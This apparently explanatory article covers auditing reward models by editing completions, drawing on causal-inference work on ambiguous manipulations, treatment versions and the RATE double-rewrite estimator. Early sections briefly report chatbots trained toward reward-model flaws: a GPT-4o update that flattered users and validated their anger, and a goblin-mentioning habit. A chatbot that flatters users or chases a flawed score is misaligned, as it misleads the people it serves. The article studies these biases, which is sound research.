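# When Edits to a Completion Change More Than Intended in Reward Model Audits

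## Reward models, audits and edited completions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a completion (the text an AI model writes in response) and returns a number estimating how much people would like that completion. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the scores stand in for human judgement, a reward model that gives extra points for something people do not want, such as padding or flattery, can train the chatbot to produce it.

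An audit of a reward model is a search for such biases. Auditors usually pick an attribute, meaning a property of a completion that one can name in words, such as length, list formatting or flattery. They edit completions to add or remove it and record how the scores change. But an edit rarely changes only that attribute, and the score reflects everything that changed.

### How a reward model learns

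*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers start with an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state, often the state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), into a score. They then collect pairs of completions to the same prompt, label which one a human annotator preferred, and adjust the model until the preferred completions tend to score higher.

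A formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects scores to choices. Write R(x, y) for the score of completion y to prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred completion and y⁻ for the rejected one. The predicted probability that a person prefers y⁺ is

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = exp R(x, y⁺) / [exp R(x, y⁺) + exp R(x, y⁻)] = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training minimises the average of −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)) over the labelled pairs. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the predictions as they were, so a score of 1.9 means nothing by itself. A difference of 0.8 does mean something: the model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring completion about 69% of the time. At a difference of 2 the figure is 88%.

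This recipe is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built this way from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained for one pass over human preference pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an alternative, the generative reward model, which writes a critique of the completion before scoring it. An editing test works the same way on both types of model.

The labels record which completion a person preferred, but not why. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have liked lists, or the answers with lists may have been better in other ways. In either case, a reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding lists.

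### Why a bias matters

Training steadily pushes a chatbot toward whatever raises its reward model score. Lambert calls the result over-optimization, in which the score keeps climbing while the quality that people care about first improves and then declines. The chatbot does get better at what the reward model measures, rather than memorising the training examples, but that measure was slightly wrong from the start.

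In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

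In the other case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in samples where the personality was switched off.

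Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading open reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. They caution that a language model may never pick up such a bias, because the text that triggers it can be very unlike anything the model would write. They still think the audit is worthwhile, because it is hard to predict which biases a model will pick up in training.

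The goblin investigation compared outputs that contained the word "goblin" with outputs that did not. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. This hardly mattered for detecting the problem, but it matters a good deal for determining exactly what the signal rewarded.

### What an edit measures

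The difference in average score between texts with and without an attribute also reflects whatever tends to accompany that attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which negative reviews might also have more typos. Auditors therefore edit a single completion to change the attribute while keeping the topic and most of the wording fixed.

Auditors aim for counterfactual pairs, which are two completions to the same prompt that are meant to differ in only one attribute. They now get these pairs from a rewriter, a language model instructed to make the edit. Reber and colleagues told theirs to make an answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". Wang and colleagues asked for minimal, targeted modifications and told the rewriter to leave mistakes in the original alone. The method is now used to remove biases as well as find them. *RewardExplainer*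 (2026) describes using GPT-4o to insert a suspected bias into rejected answers with as little rewriting as possible, then training reward models on the resulting pairs.

Two quantities are easy to confuse at this point. The edit effect is the average score change that an actual edit produces, with everything it changed:

edit effect = E[R(x, y′) − R(x, y)],

where y is the original completion, y′ is what the rewriter returned, and E stands for the average over prompts, completions and rewrites. This is always well defined. Anyone who has the reward model, the completions, the rewriter and its instruction can compute it. By the same token it is a fact about all of these together, and a different rewriter may give a different number.

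The attribute effect is the score change that would follow if the named attribute alone had changed. Reber and colleagues write it as

attribute effect = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same completion with and without the attribute, identical in every other way. When an audit report states that a reward model "is biased towards length", this is the quantity it claims to have measured. But a dataset holds at most one of the two versions, and the rewriter supplies only an approximation of the other. For a completion y that starts without the attribute, the approximation has an error

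ε = R(x, y′) − R(x, Y(1)).

For such completions, the edit effect equals the attribute effect plus the average of ε. Auditors cannot measure ε directly because they could not obtain the text Y(1).

A measure can be defined as an attribute effect but computed as an edit effect. Wang and colleagues define "bias strength" as the average score difference over pairs that differ only in the attribute, which is an attribute effect. But they compute it from rewrites, and for most attributes they save money by using the original completion as the version without the attribute, so the result is an edit effect. They acknowledge that varying one attribute may bring many correlated changes "whose effects are difficult to disentangle".

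For some attributes, it is unclear whether an attribute effect exists. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study the parallel question for human readers. They split a text into the attribute of interest and the remaining language, and define the isolated effect as the average difference in readers' responses with and without the attribute when the remaining language follows the same distribution in both conditions. This definition requires what they call overlap, which means that the remaining language must not determine whether the attribute is present. Length violates this condition if "the remaining language" means all the words, since the words determine the length. To measure the effect of length, an auditor must first specify what a longer version of the same answer keeps constant, such as the facts, the number of separate claims or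 the level of detail. Each choice gives a different attribute effect.

### An invented example

Suppose a user asks how to hard-boil an egg (the example and its scores are invented). The original completion is "Boil a medium egg for ten minutes, or perhaps a little longer, if you want the yolk to set all the way through, according to the national egg board." An auditor asks a rewriter to shorten it and gets back "Boil a medium egg for ten minutes if you want the yolk to set", with no full stop. The reward model's score rises from 1.1 to 1.9.

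The audit would count this as evidence that the reward model favours short answers. The answer has also lost a hedge, a source and its final full stop, so the same 0.8 fits several other accounts:

- The reward model gives higher scores to text without a final full stop. This is less odd than it sounds, since many reward models read the score off at the end of the text, next to where the full stop was.
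- It marks down hedges such as "or perhaps a little longer".
- It marks down references to sources, or to this source.
- Several of these effects add up and partly cancel. If losing the hedge is worth +0.9, losing the source +0.3 and being shorter −0.4, the total is still 0.8, and the reward model in fact disfavours short answers.
- The changes matter only in combination. If dropping the hedge helps only once the source is gone as well, no way of dividing the 0.8 among the separate changes is correct.
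- With the hedge and the source gone, the reward model treats "ten minutes" as a settled fact and scores the answer up for that, although nobody edited those words.

Repeating the test on a thousand answers would average out the random side effects of individual edits, but not the systematic ones. If the rewriter drops hedges whenever it shortens a text, the average effect of shortening will include the effect of losing hedges.

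### Three kinds of collateral change

Any change that an edit makes besides the intended one is a collateral change. There are three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

An incidental change is one that the edit did not need. In one example from Reber and colleagues, the rewriter was told to lengthen an answer about wrapping things in aluminium foil, and also corrected "form" to "from" in the phrase "keep them form heating". The score from the reward model, ArmoRM, rose from 0.079 to 0.095, which includes any effect of that correction. A more careful rewriter could have left the typo in place. Wang and colleagues' instruction not to repair mistakes addresses this kind of change.

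An entailed change is one that the intended change brings with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues give two answers about the benefits of exercise that are meant to show the effect of length. The short one states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also mentions jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol. Some of these additions were avoidable, but a longer answer has to contain something that the shorter one lacks, even if it is only repetition. *Text-Transport* (2023) makes a similar point about optimism, which nearly always occurs together with positive emotion. Once the positive emotion is removed, the effect of what remains is hard to interpret. Better rewriting does not solve the problem of entailed changes. Wang and colleagues steer their search away from attributes that require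 major changes to the text, which keeps entailed changes small but leaves those attributes untested.

Whether a change is incidental or entailed depends on how the auditor describes the attribute. In the egg example, shortening had to remove some words, so some loss of content was entailed. Losing the source was incidental, because the rewriter could have cut something else. Reber and colleagues note that an instruction to make a response "more helpful" describes a different attribute from an instruction to make it more helpful by "providing additional relevant information". Under the longer instruction, the added information is part of the intended change.

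An inferred change is a change in what the reward model infers about a text, even though nobody edited the words that state it. Suppose a rewriter makes a medical answer more casual by changing "The recommended dose is 400 mg" to "Yeah, so the dose is 400 mg". The figure is the same, but a reward model may treat it as less reliable, as a person might, and lower the score on grounds of accuracy, although the auditor believes the test is about tone.

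Survey researchers know this problem well from experiments on people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that describing a hypothetical country as "a democracy" also changes where respondents think the country is, so the measured effect of democracy includes some of the effect of geography. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) builds the same concern into its model of text, in which a linguistic property affects an outcome through the reader's perception of that property; in an audit, the reward model takes the reader's role.

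An auditor cannot find an inferred change by comparing the two completions, because it adds no difference in wording beyond the intended edit. For the same reason, an instruction to edit minimally does not prevent it. A survey researcher can ask respondents where they think the country is, but this is not possible with a reward model that returns only a score. Direct evidence would have to come from the model's internal activity, for instance through sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into features that people can often interpret.

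## Causal theory of ambiguous manipulations

Philosophers and epidemiologists studied the problem of entailed changes before anyone edited completions to test a reward model. They encountered it in medicine, where doctors can change a quantity such as body weight or cholesterol in several ways, with different results for the patient.

### Total cholesterol

Researchers once thought that high cholesterol caused heart attacks. They later found that one kind, LDL cholesterol, causes heart attacks and another, HDL cholesterol, prevents them. The original measurement had added the two together. Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that the sum also loses information, because nobody can work out the LDL and HDL levels from the total.

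Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, drew a general definition from this history. A manipulation of a variable is ambiguous when specifying the variable's value "underdetermines the values of underlying causal variables". Many combinations of LDL and HDL give the same total cholesterol, so setting the total is an ambiguous manipulation. A diet changes the total only by changing LDL, HDL or both.

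Their example uses made-up numbers, and each kind of cholesterol is either low or high. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of the two is high.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose two diets each raise a patient's total cholesterol from low to medium. The first raises HDL, and the risk falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The second raises LDL, and the risk doubles to 0.8. "Raise total cholesterol to medium" accurately describes both diets.

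Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways of stating the effect of setting the total to medium. A researcher could give the whole range of results, average them using prior probabilities for LDL and HDL, answer "can't tell", or report a single figure such as 0.1. They call the single figure misleading unless it comes with a warning that another manipulation might give a completely different result. Yet a randomised trial would produce a single figure. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated patients comparable but does not remove the ambiguity in the treatment. If the trial drug happened to raise HDL, the trial would find a risk of 0.1, and nothing in its data would show that the result depended on the choice of drug.

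An observational study would give another figure. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. About 73% of those with a medium total therefore have high LDL, and the average risk in the medium group is 0.61. Two trials and a survey could correctly report 0.1, 0.8 and 0.61 for the same cholesterol level. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that such hidden structure may help explain why observational and experimental studies disagree, and why some experiments do not replicate. Two audits of one reward model could reach different conclusions about length for the same reason, if their rewriters lengthen answers with different material.

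### What can still be inferred

Spirtes and Scheines wanted to know how much researchers can learn about causes from observational data if some manipulations may be ambiguous. They rely on two assumptions:

- **The Causal Markov Principle.** Once the direct causes of a variable are known, the variable is statistically independent of everything else that it does not affect. This applies to a set of variables that leaves out no common cause of any two members.
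- **The Causal Faithfulness Principle.** Variables are independent only where the causal structure requires it, and never because two effects happen to cancel.

Given these assumptions, existing algorithms can recover some causal relations from data and return "can't tell" for the others.

To show how ambiguity limits what a researcher can infer, they add two diseases to the example. HDL causes Disease 1 and LDL causes Disease 2. The researcher measures both diseases, total cholesterol and heart disease, but not LDL or HDL. Each disease is correlated with total cholesterol, but the two diseases are independent of each other. If no manipulation is ambiguous, the researcher can conclude that total cholesterol causes neither disease, because otherwise the two diseases would be correlated. If manipulations may be ambiguous, this conclusion no longer holds, because someone might raise total cholesterol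 by raising HDL, which would increase the risk of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. The correct answer changes from "no effect" to "can't tell". The researcher can still conclude that Disease 1 does not affect Disease 2.

In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, however a diet produces it: the risk is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate, and a researcher can estimate it from the data even while allowing for ambiguity. The effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1 is still indeterminate, since Disease 1 depends on HDL alone. Whether ambiguity does harm therefore depends on the outcome. Likewise, different ways of lengthening an answer might have the same effect on one reward model's score and different effects on another's.

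The usual Faithfulness Principle would rule out determinate effects because it treats the exact match between LDL and HDL as a coincidence, so they modify it to allow such matches. They leave open whether any general algorithm could be both correct and informative when manipulations may be ambiguous.

Auditors have an easier task than cholesterol researchers because they can see the whole text, produce as many versions as they like, and score each one. To find out whether lengthening has a determinate effect, they can lengthen one answer in several ways and compare the scores. They need the two principles only if they infer causes from the scores of unedited text.

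### Fat-handed interventions

Experiments can also go wrong because the intervention changes more than its target. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines sets three conditions for an intervention meant to reveal the effect of a variable X on an outcome Y. The intervention must directly cause X, have no direct connection to Y, and completely determine the distribution of X. If X and Y are associated after such an intervention, then X causes Y.

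A fat-hand intervention changes X and also changes either Y itself or some other cause of Y. If it changes another cause, Z, a researcher who has measured Z can often rescue the experiment by checking whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same value of Z. If the intervention affects Y directly, Scheines considers the problem fatal.

In the egg example, the rewriter was told to shorten the answer and also removed a source. If the auditor doesn't notice, the problem is fatal, because the missing source affects the score through a variable that is not on the auditor's list. Comparing the two completions closely can make the problem manageable, since an auditor who spots the missing source can treat the presence of a source as Z and look only at shortened answers that kept theirs. But if the rewriter drops the source every time it shortens an answer, there are no such answers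 to look at.

The rewriter could have kept the source, but any diet that raises total cholesterol must change LDL, HDL or both. A manipulation is therefore fat-handed when the additional changes are incidental, and ambiguous when they are entailed.

Spirtes shows why this distinction depends on the choice of variables. Height and weight carry the same information as their sum and difference, since either pair can be calculated from the other. An action that changes only height changes both the sum and the difference, so it intervenes on one variable in the first description and two in the second. Similarly, one cholesterol drug might change only LDL, while another might change the total but not the difference between LDL and HDL. Spirtes sees no reason to assume that the drugs doctors give will match the variables researchers have chosen.

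### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists call the same problem "versions of treatment". Miguel Hernán used the London cholera epidemic of 1854 as an example in "Does water kill?" (2016), and Lundberg's slides for a Princeton reading group, *Versions of Treatment* (2019), go through the argument step by step. Asking whether drinking water kills is too vague, so the question becomes whether a swig of fresh water kills, then whether a swig from the Broad Street pump does, and then whether it does so between 31 August and 10 September. The question still needs a comparison, such as drinking only from other pumps, and a statement of whether people who fall ill get rehydration treatment. Hernán advises refining the question "until no meaningful vagueness remains". How fast the water left the pump can stay vague, because it presumably didn't affect who died.

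Hernán applies the same standard to modern research and argues that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question. People can reach the same weight by exercising or by smoking, and their risk of death will differ.

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give this idea a notation. They write Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome under treatment a when the patient receives version k of it. If the treatment is surgery and three surgeons perform it, there are three versions. Treatment variation irrelevance is the condition that

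Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for every patient, every treatment a and any two versions k and k′ of it. For an audit, let y^k be the completion y after a rewriter has made the edit in manner k. The condition then becomes

R(x, y^k) = R(x, y^k′)

for every prompt, every completion and any two manners of making the edit. If this is true, an auditor can talk about "the" score of the longer answer without saying how it became longer.

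If the condition fails, a treatment still has an average effect. VanderWeele and Hernán define the overall effect of surgery as the difference in average outcome between giving everyone surgery, each from the surgeon they would ordinarily have had, and giving nobody surgery. They prove that researchers can estimate this effect without knowing who operated on whom, if the researchers adjust for anything that affects both the treatment and its version, such as a health plan that influences both whether patients have surgery and which surgeon they get. Randomising the treatment removes the need for this adjustment.

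The edit effect defined earlier is the same kind of average:

edit effect = E[ Σₖ P(k | x, y) · (R(x, y^k) − R(x, y)) ],

where P(k | x, y) is the probability that the rewriter makes the edit in manner k. The rewriter's habits set these weights. In medicine current practice sets them, and VanderWeele and Hernán point out that the claim that a treatment is better on average than the control always refers to that practice. Some rarely used version of the control might be better than every version of the treatment. In an audit, long answers might outscore short ones on average even though the best short answers outscore all the long ones.

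Different versions of a treatment also make it hard to apply a result from one setting to another, a point Lundberg takes from an earlier paper by Hernán and VanderWeele. For example, the effect of surgery may differ between hospitals because the surgeons differ. A similar problem can arise when researchers compare groups within one study. Lundberg's example is the effect of working more than 50 hours a week on hourly wages. If this effect seems to differ between men and women, this may be because, among people who work more than 50 hours, men and women work different numbers of hours.

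### Fifty extra words

An invented reward model shows what this means for claims about length. Suppose it counts two sorts of word. Content words add information, filler words do not, and the score is

R = 0.02 × content words − 0.01 × filler words.

A rewriter adds 50 words to an answer. The score rises by 1.0 if all 50 are content and falls by 0.5 if all are filler. If 30 are content and 20 are filler, it rises by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If a share p of the new words is content, the score changes by 1.5p − 0.5, so it rises only when more than a third of the new words are content.

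Suppose an auditor has used a rewriter that always adds 30 content words and 20 filler words, and has measured +0.4. Several claims might appear in the report:

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| This rewriter's 50-word additions raise the score by 0.4 on average. | Yes. This is the edit effect. |
| The reward model favours longer answers. | No. The sign depends on which words the rewriter adds. |
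| Each extra word is worth 0.008 points. | Only for additions with the same mix. No single word is worth 0.008. |
| Adding 50 words changes the score by somewhere between −0.5 and +1.0. | Yes, but the +0.4 does not establish it. The auditor would have to try other mixes. |
| The reward model rewards padding. | No. Padding lowers the score. |

If the formula had been R = 0.01 × words, every way of adding 50 words would have raised the score by 0.5. Treatment variation irrelevance would hold, and "the reward model favours longer answers" would be true without qualification. The auditor cannot tell from the single result of +0.4 whether the reward model is of this kind or like the one in the example.

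The direction of the edit can also change the conclusion. One auditor lengthens answers by adding 50 words of content, and the score rises by 1.0. Another tests the same reward model by cutting 50 words of filler from answers, and the score rises by 0.5. The first reports a bias towards long answers and the second a bias towards short ones, although both measured the scores correctly.

Lundberg's point about groups also applies here. Suppose 80% of what the rewriter adds is content when the prompt is about programming, where there is usually another detail to explain, and 20% is content when the prompt is small talk. The score rises by 0.7 for programming and falls by 0.2 for small talk. The auditor might conclude that the reward model rewards long answers only in technical conversations, but it scores both kinds of conversation with the same formula.

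### Three remedies

The epidemiologists' work suggests three ways of dealing with versions. One is to specify the treatment further, as Hernán does with the water. The auditor in the example would test "words that add information" instead of "length". This gives a clearer claim, but the new attribute has versions of its own, since the added information may be true or false, and relevant or not. Auditors can stop when the remaining differences no longer affect the score, but they do not know beforehand where that point is. Lundberg thinks some vagueness is unavoidable in social science.

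Another remedy is to vary the version deliberately and record it. VanderWeele and Hernán show that researchers who know which version each patient received can estimate the effect of a named version, provided that patients who received different versions are otherwise comparable. Lundberg recommends randomising the detailed treatment wherever possible. Suppose the auditor adds a second rewriter, whose 50-word additions contain 10 content words and 40 filler words and lower the score by 0.2. If a content word is worth a and a filler word is worth b, then

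30a + 20b = 0.4

10a + 40b = −0.2,

which gives a = 0.02 and b = −0.01. Two rewriters are enough to recover the whole formula, but only because the example has just two kinds of word, the auditor can tell them apart, and their effects simply add up. None of this is safe to assume for a real reward model. Two rewriters with the same mix of words would have told the auditor nothing new.

The last remedy is to accept an average and choose which one to estimate. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss research by Taubman and colleagues on what would happen to heart disease if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. In one programme, people who now exercise less would do exactly 30 minutes. In another, each of them would do an amount drawn at random from the amounts done by similar people who already exercise for 30 minutes or more. Both programmes fit the description, and each has its own well-defined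 effect.

An auditor can do the same with length. Suppose that 80% of the additional words in the chatbot's own long answers are content. An average weighted to match them would be +0.7, compared with +0.4 for the rewriter's mix, and would be more relevant to anyone who wants to know how the reward model treats that chatbot. However, the auditor needs a source for the weights, and an average can be well defined without matching anything that people could do. VanderWeele and Hernán illustrate this with a study of 229 older adults in which people in the lonelier half later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point depression scale, after adjustment for other factors. If the study had adjusted for everything relevant, this figure would estimate the result of a trial that nobody could run, in which each person in one group was given a level of loneliness drawn from the lonelier half of the population,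 and each person in the other group a level drawn from the less lonely half.

### The case for vague causes

Some epidemiologists think Hernán's standard is too strict. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that it would stop researchers from treating obesity, high cholesterol or a BRCA1 mutation as causes, although epidemiologists have studied such states successfully. Researchers also could not attribute a number of deaths to obesity, because losing weight through exercise and through liposuction may affect mortality differently. Their critics answered that an intervention only has to be well defined, and need not be something people can carry out. Broadbent and colleagues, in *Authors' Reply* (2016), responded that the critics had never explained what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

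Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, defends vague causes on other grounds. His *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* treats manipulations as "merely convenient means of interrogating nature". On this view, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone has specified a way to change it. Pearl's answer to the problem of versions, as Lundberg gives it, is that a correct causal graph has no hidden versions. If the effect of weight seems to depend on whether people lost it by smoking or by exercising, smoking and exercise belong in the graph as separate causes of death. The dispute continues in *Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates how the assumption of well-defined interventions fares in applied research.

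Pearl's answer works well for incidental changes. Smoking affects health apart from its effect on weight, just as losing a source can affect a score apart from its effect on length, and a graph can show the two routes separately. His answer works less well for entailed changes, because content words are part of the length rather than a separate cause that accompanies it. Spirtes and Scheines mark this difference in their graphs by drawing the links from LDL and HDL to total cholesterol as definitions rather than causes.

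Length might nevertheless be a separate variable inside the reward model. The model could keep a running count of words and use it to compute the score. The score would then depend causally on length in Pearl's sense, and a researcher could in principle change the count without changing the text. "The reward model rewards length" could therefore be true even though no edit to a text can isolate the effect of length. An auditor would need evidence from inside the model to establish this.

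Vague findings can also be useful. The link between total cholesterol and heart disease was misleading as dietary advice, but it did concern the right group of substances. Likewise, an edit effect clearly different from zero shows that something in the edit affects the score. An auditor can then find the cause with much less effort than an epidemiologist, who may need years of new data. Auditors can reasonably publish a vague result as a lead, as long as they do not present it as a fact about what the reward model rewards.

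### Information equivalence

The examples so far concern differences that are visible in the text or measurable in the blood. The closest model for inferred changes is Dafoe and colleagues' work on survey experiments. Their main example is a study in which people read about a country developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support attacking it. Half read that the country is "a democracy" and half that it is "not a democracy". The researchers want to know how respondents' beliefs about democracy affect their support for an attack.

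Let Z be the wording that a respondent sees, D the belief that it is meant to change, and B the respondent's beliefs about the background, such as where the country is. Information equivalence is the condition that

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

for every respondent, meaning that the wording changes no background beliefs. If this fails, the wording can influence the answer through B as well as through D. The difference between the two groups is still a valid estimate of the effect of the wording, but it need not bear any relation to the effect of believing that the country is a democracy. Randomising who reads which wording does not help, because the wording itself is what changes the background beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed published experiments of this type and found that only 14% showed any awareness of the problem.

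They also propose a way to predict which background beliefs will change. Suppose respondents know roughly which characteristics go together in the real world and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Then the factors that confound observational studies of democracy and war, such as trade, geography and culture, should distort the experiment too. For example, democracies are more often European, which would explain why the label "democracy" changes where respondents place the country. Their four survey experiments were consistent with the predicted pattern.

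If reward models behave in the same way, editing will not fully remove the correlations that auditors hope to avoid by using it. Suppose casually written medical answers in the training data were often wrong. An auditor who compares casual and formal answers from a dataset will measure the effect of that difference in accuracy along with the effect of tone. An auditor who edits only the tone, as in the example of the 400 mg dose, may also measure both effects, through an inferred change in accuracy. The evidence from Dafoe and colleagues concerns people, so this hypothesis about reward models still needs testing.

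Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways of keeping background beliefs equal, two of which have a plausible counterpart in an audit:

- **Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract.** This did not work.
- **Stating the background details explicitly.** This helped with the details stated and with others closely related to them, but not with the rest. An auditor could add to both versions of the medical answer that the 400 mg figure comes from the package leaflet. That might keep the model's view of the dose constant, but not its view of, say, the writer's training.
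- **Describing a scenario in which the attribute arose by chance.** This tended to reduce the differences in all background beliefs, though it raised other issues. An auditor could use a prompt in which the user asks for a casual reply, so that the tone has an explanation unrelated to reliability. The reward model might then give the casual answer extra points for following the request, which would be a new problem.

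They recommend checking for failures with placebo tests, which measure beliefs that the wording should not have changed. A good placebo belief is one that the wording could plausibly shift, that would affect the outcome if it shifted, and that concerns something the attribute does not affect in the real world. An auditor who can read a reward model's internal features could use the same criteria to choose which ones to check. In the medical example, a feature active on unreliable claims would be a better choice than one active on informal words, since the edit is supposed to change the informal words.

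### Whether an entailed change counts

An entailed change can be part of the attribute's effect or a distortion of it. For survey experiments, Dafoe and colleagues decide which it is by considering what the attribute affects in the real world. A country's continent does not depend on its form of government, so beliefs about the continent should stay constant. If becoming a democracy led a country to trade more, the extra trade would be one of the effects of democracy, and holding it constant would hide part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

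Length and content have no causal order, because a writer adds both with the same words. What to hold constant therefore depends on the question, and three reasonable questions have different answers for the invented reward model.

To test whether the reward model rewards words that add nothing, the auditor must hold content constant. The effect of 50 more words is then −0.5. Any added content would distort this estimate.

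To predict whether training against this reward model will make a chatbot write longer answers, we should count the effect of added content, because the chatbot can add content to raise its score. Training favours whatever scores best, so the chatbot would tend to add content and drop filler rather than copy the rewriter's mix of 30 content words and 20 filler words. Its answers could become longer or shorter, depending on how much content it could add and how much filler it could drop. Inferred changes also count. If the reward model lowers the score of a casual answer because it treats the tone as a sign that the answer is unreliable, training will still discourage the casual tone.

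To tell whether the reward model favours long answers more than people do, we need a second formula for people's judgements. Suppose a content word adds 0.02 to both scores, while a filler word subtracts 0.03 from people's score but only 0.01 from the reward model's. Adding 30 content words and 20 filler words then leaves people's score unchanged but raises the reward model's by 0.4. The whole difference comes from the filler, which this reward model penalises too little compared with people.

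## Experiments with a known answer: rewriting twice

After deciding which collateral changes should count towards the result, an auditor still has to remove the effect of the others. Careful instructions aren't enough, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer tends to fix its spelling as well. Reber and colleagues developed a method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), that cancels such changes without identifying them. The rewriter edits each completion twice, first switching the attribute and then switching it back. The auditor compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's. Both rewrites should be well spelled, so spelling should no longer affect the difference.

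They tested the method on data for which they could work out the right answer in advance, then applied it to public reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the method to build the pairs for their comparison with human judgements.

### Three estimators

Take a dataset in which some completions have the attribute and others do not. The naive estimator involves no editing:

naive = (average score of completions with the attribute) − (average score of completions without it).

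This is the comparison that auditors edit completions to avoid, because it also measures whatever accompanies the attribute in the dataset.

The other two estimators need a rewriter. Re(y, 1) is the text it returns when instructed to give completion y the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is the text it returns when instructed to remove it.

| Estimator | If the original has the attribute | If the original lacks the attribute |
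|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Each entry is the score of the text with the attribute minus the score of the text without it, so a positive number always means the reward model favours the attribute. The single rewrite gives the edit effect defined earlier, with its sign reversed when the edit removes the attribute.

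The answer about aluminium foil, in which the rewriter corrected "form" to "from", shows how much the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates can differ. The short original scored 0.079 and the longer rewrite 0.095. When the rewriter shortened the text again, the score rose to 0.104. The estimated effect of length is +0.017 with the single rewrite and −0.009 with the double rewrite.

The auditor then averages these differences over the dataset. The average over completions that originally had the attribute is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). The average over those that lacked it is the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU). With n₁ completions in the first group and n₀ in the second, the overall average treatment effect is

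ATE = (n₁ · ATT + n₀ · ATU) / (n₁ + n₀).

The ATT and ATU can differ. Adding detail to a one-line answer might raise its reward a lot, while trimming an essay might barely change its reward. An auditor who worries that training will make a terse chatbot long-winded should look at the ATU for length.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost Reber and colleagues only about $60. The method does need supervision. When a completion was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to. Some completions also had no clear value of the attribute before rewriting. In one, a neutral question about folding clothes, two changes of sentiment turned "always the same size" into "annoyingly the same size".

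### Why the errors cancel

The proof that RATE works divides a completion into three parts. W is the attribute, equal to 1 or 0. Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic and the language. The third part, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is everything else that rewriting may disturb, such as spelling, punctuation and choice of words. The proof needs two assumptions:

- **Rewriting errors do not depend on direction.** Each rewrite leaves Z as it was and draws a new ξ at random from a single distribution. That distribution belongs to the rewriter, and it is the same whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it, and whether it is working on a person's text or on its own.
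- **Errors add to the reward without interaction.** The score is a sum, R = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ). A typo therefore costs the same number of points in a long answer as in a short one.

Now take a completion that has the attribute. The first rewrite removes the attribute and draws ξ′, so it scores A(x, 0, Z) + B(x, ξ′). The second rewrite restores the attribute and draws ξ″, so it scores A(x, 1, Z) + B(x, ξ″). The difference is

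[A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z)] + [B(x, ξ″) − B(x, ξ′)].

The first bracket is the attribute effect for this completion. The second is zero on average, because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, but it can be nonzero for a single completion, so RATE needs a large sample. The remaining random error shrinks with the square root of the number of completions, so halving it takes four times as many.

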